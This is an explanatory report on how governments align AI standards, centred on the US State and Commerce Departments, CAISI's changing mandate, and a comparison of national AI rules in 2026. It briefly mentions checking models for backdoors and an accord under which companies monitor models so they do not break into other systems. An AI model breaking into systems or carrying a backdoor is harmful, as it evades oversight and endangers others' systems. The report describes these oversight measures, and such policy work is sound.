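# Aligning AI safety standards between governments: the work of the US State and Commerce Departments

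## What it means to align AI standards between governments

Aligning AI standards between governments means making countries' AI rules, technical documents and tests compatible, so that work a developer does to satisfy one country counts in another. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles. In *Jerry Sheehan’s speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* (2025), the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation called them the first intergovernmental standards on AI. The US government published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023, and the European Union adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. In November 2024 ten government testing bodies formed an international network. These efforts grew out of different legal traditions and were not designed to work together.

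The State and Commerce Departments do much of the American share of this work. The State Department negotiates with other governments. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Nine partner countries joined the US in a further declaration in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

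The Commerce Department promotes trade and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST helps industry write voluntary standards and houses the government's centre for testing AI models. The centre was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, when federal agencies began to call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI).

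### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from trade law. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds all WTO members, distinguishes technical regulations from standards. A technical regulation sets mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or how it is made, such as the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems keep technical documentation. A standard covers the same kind of matter and comes from a recognised body, but compliance is voluntary. An example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems.

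A voluntary standard can become compulsory when a buyer or a legislature demands it. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, which became a de facto requirement through a US executive order and government purchasing rules. The meaning of "standard" also varies between countries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) notes that China's domestic AI standards are mandatory. A Chinese and an American official who both promise to "follow standards" may therefore be promising different things.

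Conformity assessment is any procedure for determining whether a product or organisation meets a regulation or standard. It can be strict or very light. The *Trade Guide*, a handbook for exporters from Commerce's International Trade Administration, lists laboratory tests, independent certification and a supplier's own declaration. For AI, the leading example is Article 43 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete an assessment before putting it on the market.

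A trustworthy-AI framework is looser than a standard. It sets out goals, such as safety, fairness and transparency, and a process for finding and handling the risks to them. The best-known American example is NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). It has no pass mark, so a company can use it poorly without failing.

A model evaluation is an experiment to find out what an AI model can do or how it behaves. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights anyone can download, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. An evaluation produces a finding, such as the share of hacking tasks a model solves. It becomes a conformity assessment only when someone has set a requirement to compare the finding with.

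### One model, four places

Suppose a developer wants to release one language model in the EU, the UK, Japan and California, both as a general assistant and as the basis for a tool that ranks job applicants. The EU's AI Act classifies the ranking tool as high-risk, while British regulators apply broad principles sector by sector. Japan's 2025 AI law relies mainly on guidance and cooperation, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Although the model is identical in all four places, the developer's obligations depend on where it sells the model and, as Wasi and colleagues stress, on what customers use it for.

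Officials usually describe the remedy as interoperability, a word with three distinct senses that policy documents often run together.

The first sense concerns legal regimes. Faveri and colleagues define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for example when several countries write the same standard into their laws. It does not require identical laws. Sheehan says full harmonisation is not an aim of the OECD and speaks of compatibility instead. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, takes the same position. If the developer can use one risk file to answer regulators in both Brussels and London, the two regimes are interoperable to that extent, even if one regulator then asks for more.

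Measurements can also be interoperable. If they aren't, two governments may agree completely on the law and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose both governments require the ranking tool to treat two groups of applicants fairly. Wasi and colleagues observe that fairness has no universally correct definition and mention two common measures. Equalized odds compares the tool's error rates in the two groups, while disparate impact compares the share of each group that the tool selects.

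If 100 people apply from each group, 50 in group A and 20 in group B might be qualified. The tool selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups, so a laboratory that tests for equalized odds finds nothing wrong. But the tool selects 45 people from group A (40 + 5) and 24 from group B (16 + 8), a ratio of about 0.53. A laboratory that applies the common rule of thumb that this ratio should be at least 0.8 will fail the tool, though neither laboratory has made a mistake.

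Safety tests have the same problem. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The evidence can include benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) traces a weakness in such evidence to the lack of standard methods, which makes the results hard for others to verify or reproduce.

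In the third sense, the one engineers use, standards are aligned if they let systems work with one another. This has become pressing with AI agents, programs that act for a user over hours, writing code or buying goods. When CAISI launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* described the danger as a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption. Making systems work together would do little to align standards in the other two senses. The developer's agent might work smoothly with the booking systems of a British company and a Japanese one, but the developer could still be breaking the law in one of the two countries.

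### Four rungs of alignment

Governments can align their AI standards at different levels, from slight to extensive, and each level saves developers more work than the one below it.

| Rung | What the governments agree on | What the developer gains | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What counts as an "AI system" or an "incident" | One description of its product and one incident log serve everywhere | Work out each country's duties from scratch |
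| Mapped frameworks | Which parts of one framework correspond to which parts of another | It can reuse documents and see where the gaps are | Fill the gaps and persuade each regulator |
| Shared standards | One document on how to do or measure something | One design and one test method | Repeat the test for any authority that wants its own |
| Accepted results | That a test in one country counts in the other | One test | Meet local duties that the test does not cover |

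The first step, agreeing on basic concepts, has taken years. Sheehan recalls that OECD members found it far from simple to agree on what an AI system is. Their definition has since informed the AI Act, a US statute and the Council of Europe's AI convention. He also warns that standards written without common concepts can reinforce the fragmentation they were meant to prevent.

The usual tool on the second rung is a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* predicts lower enforcement costs for regulators and lower compliance costs for firms. The OECD also issued guidance for companies in February 2026, and AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian government, mentions plans for an online tool to compare national frameworks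 with that guidance. A crosswalk isn't binding, so a British regulator may or may not give the developer credit for following the AI RMF.

Shared standards carry legal weight even when they are voluntary. Under the WTO agreement, a government that regulates must base its rules on relevant international standards where these exist, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. If it does so in pursuit of a listed aim, such as safety or national security, other members must presume that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless someone shows otherwise. The agreement may not apply to some AI models, however, because it covers products but not services, and a model that customers use over the internet looks much like a service.

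Governments save the most when they accept each other's test results and certificates. CEIMIA's *Policy Brief* (2026), from a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, urges governments to invest in making audit results and certificates portable across borders. They can do this without first completing every lesser form of alignment. Under the WTO treaty, members should accept each other's results whenever possible, even when their procedures differ, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. So two countries with different standards could accept each other's tests if each trusted the other's laboratories. In the US, however, a developer's certificate that federal officials recognised would not automatically satisfy California. The treaty makes the federal government fully responsible for state and local authorities' observance of these rules, and obliges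 it to take positive measures to support that, but it does not place the duty on the state itself.

### Why governments want alignment, and why they hold back

The most common argument for aligning standards is about cost. A firm that sells in several countries must find out which rules apply to it and often prove the same thing several times. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that this burden falls mainly on mid-sized companies, which must sell in fewer places or accept legal risk, while large companies can keep a compliance team for each jurisdiction. Faveri and colleagues cite mobile phones as a precedent. Two incompatible network standards in the 1990s and early 2000s favoured companies such as Nokia and Qualcomm and shut out small handset makers that could not afford to support both. Google's philanthropic arm funded their work, though the report's claim that fragmentation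 protects the biggest firms is not flattering to Google.

Trade ministries see the same costs as a barrier to exports. It is unclear how high this barrier is for AI. Faveri and colleagues cite a finding by APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, that effective digital trade rules raise digital trade by between 11% and 44% in successive years. That finding covers digital trade as a whole, so it is not a reliable forecast for AI standards.

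Safety gives governments a different kind of motive to align standards, because a model can harm a country that never licensed it. As Sheehan remarks, a developer can build a system in one country with data from another and deploy it worldwide, and border checks can't stop the weights once they are public. Governments therefore have reason to care how well others test their models and to want to hear quickly when something goes wrong. Even rivals share this interest. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, though VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet operating.

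Concern for sovereignty works against alignment. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led a delegation that included under secretaries from the State and Commerce Departments. According to NewsX's *U.S. Promotes AI Sovereignty, Adoption, And Exports At India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he called for rejecting global governance of AI and warned of "bureaucracies and centralized control". In the same speech he invited other countries to build on American technology. His objection to international authority over AI leaves room for common technical standards, particularly ones that suit American suppliers. The French or Indian government might feel that depending on foreign suppliers threatens its sovereignty at least as much as international authority does.

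Governments also have an interest in writing the common standard themselves, because whoever writes it has to adapt least. NIST's description of CAISI's mission includes work to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards" and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. China also plays an extensive role in the international standards bodies. A government that expects its own approach to prevail has little reason to compromise, and it may be encouraged to wait if others are moving closer to its approach without any concessions on its part. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes American and foreign approaches growing closer as other governments turn from regulation towards economic growth, and cites the EU's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act.

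A common standard can also become a trade barrier. Wasi and colleagues, who favour common protocols, admit that this happens when established firms capture the standard-setting process or when small firms cannot afford to comply.

Differences in values are harder to resolve through negotiation. Faveri and colleagues contrast the EU's focus on human rights with the market-driven American approach and with Chinese rules that serve national security and the government's values. The WTO agreement allows for such differences by letting each country protect health, safety and the environment at the level it considers appropriate, as long as it does not use this as cover for protectionism. The EU can therefore keep treating the developer's hiring tool as high-risk while Japan does not.

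Disagreement of this kind most affects efforts to align laws. Two governments that disagree about how many errors a hiring tool may make can still count the errors in the same way, and they can also use the same tests for dangerous capabilities. VOA reported that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI systems. Neither government intended to adopt the other's rules at the time.

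## Who can speak and sign for the United States

No single official can agree to an AI standard on behalf of the United States, write it into law and make companies follow it. Private bodies write most American standards, the State Department controls the making of international agreements, and the Commerce Department employs many of the technical experts. Since 2025 the White House has taken over part of each department's role. A foreign official who wants an agreement therefore has to find out who has the authority to make it.

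### Private bodies write the standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, in which companies, researchers and officials write documents together. An agency may use another standard only if the consensus standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, and the agency's head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Under OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests and allow appeals. The circular lets federal employees join the body's committees and vote, but only on equal terms with other members.

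Supporters of this system usually argue that the people who build a technology understand it best and will more readily adopt a document they helped write. Its weakness is that large firms can afford to send more engineers than small ones. It also makes negotiating awkward for diplomats, because the secretary of commerce can promise to send experts to a committee but can't promise that the committee will agree on a particular text, or on any text before the next summit.

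The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, is the US member. On AI, ISO works through a joint committee with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards. A US group of companies, academics and agencies, including NIST, debates each draft and settles the American position before ANSI casts the vote. China's member is a government agency, so the Chinese government can instruct its delegation in a way that the US government can't.

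The ITU is a treaty organisation whose members are governments. The State Department leads the American delegation, with help from other agencies and companies. A Japanese official who wanted American support for a standard on AI agents would lobby American companies if the draft were before ISO, and the State Department if it were before the ITU.

### State controls the signing of agreements

A binding agreement with another government needs the State Department's approval, even if another agency is responsible for the subject. Under the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 departmental circular, an agency must get authority from the secretary of state, or from a senior official acting for the secretary, before it negotiates or signs. The agency submits a draft or outline of the agreement, along with a legal memorandum on which law allows the United States to make the agreement and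 whether Congress would have to act to carry it out. State's lawyers review the request, and other agencies with an interest can comment. If State authorises only the negotiations, the agency must come back for permission to sign.

The lawyers also have to decide whether the document is an international agreement. Under State's regulations, that depends mainly on whether the parties intend to be legally bound, and also on whether the commitments are significant and specific enough to enforce. The document's title doesn't determine the answer, since some memoranda of understanding are binding and others aren't.

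The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required State to send Congress the text of each executive agreement, a binding agreement that the president makes without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Congress amended the act in December 2022, and State must now report every month and include non-binding documents that are likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy.

The act also bars agencies from concluding a binding agreement without consulting the secretary of state, but this rule does not cover non-binding documents. The White House science office therefore did not need Circular 175 authority to sign the Technology Prosperity Deals, a set of non-binding memoranda with the UK, Japan and South Korea. An agency that wants to sign quickly has good reason to choose a non-binding text, although its partner cannot enforce it.

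### What each part of Commerce can offer

Five parts of the Commerce Department deal with AI abroad, and their powers differ greatly.

| Body | Its work on AI | What it can offer another government |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Studies how to measure AI systems and sends experts to standards committees | Joint research and support for a draft standard |
| CAISI, also inside NIST | Tests American and foreign models | Shared test methods, and results where its agreements with developers allow |
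| International Trade Administration | Helps exporters and presses governments to remove trade barriers | Access to American companies and advice on dealing with them |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | Advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy | Policy positions and support for State's delegation at the ITU |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Licenses exports of sensitive technology | Licensing decisions that companies must obey |

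BIS has by far the most direct power over AI companies, while CAISI depends on their cooperation. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) described CAISI's memoranda with frontier developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and a federal purchasing agency. The memoranda provide for access to models before and after release and for confidential sharing of results. CAISI has no legal means of obtaining a model that a developer withholds, so any promise to share test results with the UK or Japan depends partly on the goodwill of private firms.

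Responsibilities within NIST are also blurred. Under the same briefing, CAISI is to shape "the international environment" so that other countries adopt American AI, while the laboratory is to position the United States to dominate technical standards. CAISI chairs TRAINS, a taskforce that brings agencies together to test models for national security risks. Its members include the Energy Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon, but State is not listed. American diplomats may therefore have to discuss test results that their department did not help produce.

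### How the mandate changed

Section 11 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, divided the international work on AI between State and Commerce. State led diplomacy outside military and intelligence matters, including efforts towards an international framework for managing AI's risks. Commerce led on standards, in coordination with State, and had 270 days to produce a plan.

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, published in July 2024, separated subjects that were ready for standards, such as terminology and risk management, from those that needed more research first. It left the drafting to bodies led by the private sector. Commerce owed the president a progress report 180 days later, in late January 2025, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, while standards committees often need several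 years to finish a document. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump described his predecessor's policy as an attempt to "paralyze this industry".

In June 2025, the Commerce Department announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, would continue under the name CAISI. The announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also directed CAISI to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models and to guard against foreign regulation.

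Giving one office both jobs makes some sense, because someone who tests models can explain to a foreign regulator why a proposed rule would measure the wrong thing. But the two jobs require different kinds of trust. A European official may decide not to share an unfinished test method with CAISI because its mandate includes opposing European rules.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 again named State and Commerce together. Under its third pillar, on international diplomacy and security, the two departments are to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. According to the plan, international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the ITU, have produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. Biden's order had asked for a framework built with other governments,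 whereas the plan asks American officials to win support for a position Washington has already chosen. Because the plan is a policy document, it gave neither department new legal powers. NIST counts more than 25 actions in the plan that name it directly, which is a heavy load for an agency with such a small AI testing centre.

### State loses its digital bureau

When the plan appeared, State had just dismantled the bureau best placed to carry out the plan's diplomatic part. The department had created the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022 under a Senate-confirmed ambassador, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Love-Grayer of Congress's audit office testified in *Cyber Diplomacy* that the bureau had about $24 million a year in funding and 108 positions. The bureau negotiated on networks, cybersecurity and digital freedom, and aimed to have a trained digital officer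 in every embassy by the end of 2024.

Even then, authority over AI was unclear. A separate envoy's office for emerging technology reported directly to the secretary of state, and the bureau's officials told the auditors that the two offices overlapped where AI policy involved internet governance. The department deliberately shared responsibilities across its offices. In May 2024 the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* nevertheless asserted that State would lead the other agencies in setting and coordinating digital diplomacy.

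The reorganisation under Secretary of State Marco Rubio ended that arrangement. *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, by a former State employee who worked with the bureau, recounts that the department fired more than a thousand civil servants in 2025 and dismantled the bureau that July. The writer, who had resigned a month earlier expecting this, is openly critical. In the same account, Brian Street, a former deputy director at the bureau, says its foreign assistance had paid for secure equipment, often from European firms such as Nokia, that poorer countries could choose over cheaper Chinese offers. The White House had already suspended foreign assistance in January 2025, which stopped much of this work before the layoffs began.

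In March 2026 State launched a Bureau of Emerging Threats. According to Expert Insights' *US Launches Bureau Of Emerging Threats* (2026), it has five offices, covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. The diplomat Anny Vu leads it and reports to the under secretary for arms control and international security. State had not disclosed the bureau's budget or staffing at the launch. The bureau focuses on terrorism and on threats from states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That focus may suit talks about dangerous uses of AI, but a developer that wants to use one risk file in both London and Tokyo has no obvious advocate there. State's most prominent AI initiative, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains.

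### A small centre without a statute

CAISI was much smaller than the digital bureau that State gave up. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over two years. It reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two accounts are consistent, since both imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

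The difference shows in developers' reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer points out that these reports list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is imperfect, because CAISI may report weaknesses that developers don't publish. But it helps explain why a foreign government might turn to Britain first for technical advice about American models.

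CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him because it discovered he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director.

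The administration also reduced what the centre publishes. According to Transformer, Commerce removed a description of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. The halt was either incomplete or came late in the month, because NIST's website lists the assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out only on 16 June. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. Foreign laboratories can learn little from unpublished test results and cannot check them.

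Several bills would give the centre a basis in law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and that the committee put off a decision on more money. According to Transformer, the bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, and State is one candidate because of its diplomatic expertise.

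In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said the centre perhaps deserved more money than even the proposed amendments would have given it, but he did not want the question of funding to endanger the bill. FedScoop reported that Obernolte's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. A Senate bill would add coordinated work on international standards to the centre's duties, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

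A more demanding proposal came in November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would have Commerce write binding rules and require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The bill would create a federal requirement that a foreign test might help to satisfy, which American officials now lack in talks with foreign regulators.

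By mid-September, none of the science committee's AI bills had reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI, and might help it recruit. It would not guarantee that the centre keeps its staff or influence, as the fate of State's digital bureau shows.

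### The shift to the White House

The centre's formal mandate is a poor guide to who makes decisions. In 2026 Commerce used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer found that CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, with little effect on the outcome. The people who influenced the decision included the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. British officials would have needed contacts beyond CAISI to follow American policy that week.

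Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), issued in June 2026, also moved part of the formal authority. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the design of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Commerce, acting through NIST, is only one of the offices they consult. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. The secrecy makes alignment harder because another government can't adopt a threshold, or compare its own tests with one, unless the NSA shares it.

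In October the White House prepared to take over some of the management of the centre, by then called CAISSI. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science office's director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the move. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Organisation charts may therefore show little of the change.

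On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office as members, and reports that the group answers to Trump and Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, who also leads the talks with Beijing. None of these members comes from State or Commerce. The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play (*Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, STL.News, 2026), so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

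DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, that Clayton would also run the national cyber director's office until the Senate confirmed a new director. If the October plan still holds, some of CAISSI's senior staff now answer in part to the head of American intelligence.

The centre may gain influence. Its tests carried little weight when it was several levels down in the Commerce Department. Officials close to the president may get a better hearing and, as some told the Associated Press, more money. They could also tell a foreign partner what the White House would accept with more confidence. Critics instead expect political staff to play down or alter findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, sees a wider move to treat model safety as a matter of national security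 and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

The record so far favours the critics, though it is short. If Lutnick issued his invitation in April, the White House was already helping to manage the centre when the administration stopped it from publishing, and the tests of Mythos and Fable still had little influence. That doesn't prove the closer ties caused either problem. Access to the president helps when governments negotiate a political agreement on aligning standards, but when they decide whether to rely on each other's test results, they need to know that nobody altered the findings.

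The White House has also claimed a say over terminology. Executive Order 14434, of 29 September, adopts the term "Super Intelligence" in official documents but not in statutes. For now the term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". But *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order also gave Kratsios 60 days to send the president a proposed legal definition, which could modify or replace the existing one. Only Congress can enact it. If Congress chose a definition far from the OECD's, American and foreign laws would cover different systems, and the developer would lose even the most basic form of alignment, a shared description of its product.

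### Does the promise bind anyone?

Four questions help to establish what an American official's promise is worth.

1. Do both sides intend the text to be legally binding? If it states that it creates no legal obligations, the promise is political.
2. Did State authorise it? A binding agreement needs Circular 175 authority, and State should report it to Congress under the Case-Zablocki Act.
3. Can the signer's agency compel whoever has to act? BIS can refuse a licence, but CAISSI cannot force a developer to hand over a model, and ANSI's members can vote against a standard that the government favours.
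4. What would it take to undo it? A president can revoke an executive order in a day. Repealing a statute takes Congress, though a department can still starve the office that the statute created.

Suppose a CAISI official signs a non-binding memorandum in London, promising that the United States will accept British safety tests of a developer's language model. Because the memorandum is non-binding, the official needs no authority from State to sign it. It would also do little to change the developer's legal duties, because federal law does not require a safety test before release that the British result could satisfy, and California's disclosure rules would still apply in full. In effect, the official has promised only that CAISI won't repeat the British tests, and a new director or the White House could reverse that promise without telling Congress.

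## Finding where national rules conflict

An official who wants to align two countries' rules first has to find out exactly where they differ. Summaries are a poor guide, since two laws that both "require incident reporting" may set different deadlines, such as three days and fifteen. Comparing the rules duty by duty for a single product works better. For each duty, the official needs to establish what triggers it, what the developer must do, by when and for which authority, and the penalty for failing to do it. The official also needs to check whether each text is in force, because much of what is described as AI law consists of proposals, postponed provisions and promises to act.

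Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which sells one language model and a hiring tool built on it, also enters New York, South Korea and China. These are the main rules for the model itself in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the duties | Main duties on the developer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Any general-purpose model; more duties above 10^25 training operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the threshold also risk assessment, adversarial testing, security and incident reports | Binding; fines up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
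| UK | No threshold for models | Existing laws, applied by each sector's regulator; safety testing by agreement | No statute specific to advanced models |
| Japan | Developing or using AI in business | Cooperate with government policy and follow guidelines | Statute without penalties |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | Manage risks over the model's life and report to the science ministry | Binding; fines up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
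| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Security assessment, registration, content control, labels on AI output | Binding |
| California | More than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Same as California | Much the same, plus registration and a fee for large developers | Binding from 1 January 2027; $1 million, then up to $3 million |
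| US federal government | Hacking ability above a classified level | Give the government early access | Voluntary |

Maximum fines differ even more than the duties. The EU can fine a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The EU AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does in some other way.

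The hiring tool is on a different timetable. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European standards to support them were late. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An official comparing regimes should list these duties as postponed, but not the duties on the underlying model, which the omnibus does not delay.

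In Asia, the developer's duties depend largely on how it offers the model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public, so they don't apply to a company that uses a model only internally. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring, whatever the model's size, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Japan's law places few binding duties on the developer.

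California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law's text, available in Georgetown University's AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. New York had passed a broader law, the RAISE Act, but amended it in March 2026 to follow California's. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an analysis by the law firm MoFo, the change should ease compliance for companies that operate in both states.

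California may soon add to its AI rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification bodies and a register of AI auditors. On 18 November he released an expert panel's recommendations, which go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which now choose their own. All of these changes need legislation, and legislators return on 7 December.

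### What Washington asks for

The federal government has no comparable law. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the June 2026 executive order set a 60-day deadline for its classified hacking test and its voluntary framework for developers. Leading AI companies met officials at the White House in early August to settle how this would work. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the government did not publish the result. In September a group of organisations asked for its release, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed it to write sound legislation.

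On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

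Trump called the accord "morally binding". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that it creates no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, and the text acknowledges that legislators might later turn the four steps into law.

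This omission makes it harder to align standards. A European regulator could study a single audit method shared by all six companies and decide how much of it to accept. If each company instead hires its own auditor to apply its own method, the regulator would have to assess six private arrangements, perhaps without seeing any of the reports.

### The fight over state law

It is uncertain whether California and New York will keep their laws, because the administration wants a single, light national rule, and a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws (preemption). In AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes". His argument should also appeal to foreign governments, because a single rule would let them negotiate with one American regulator instead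 of several.

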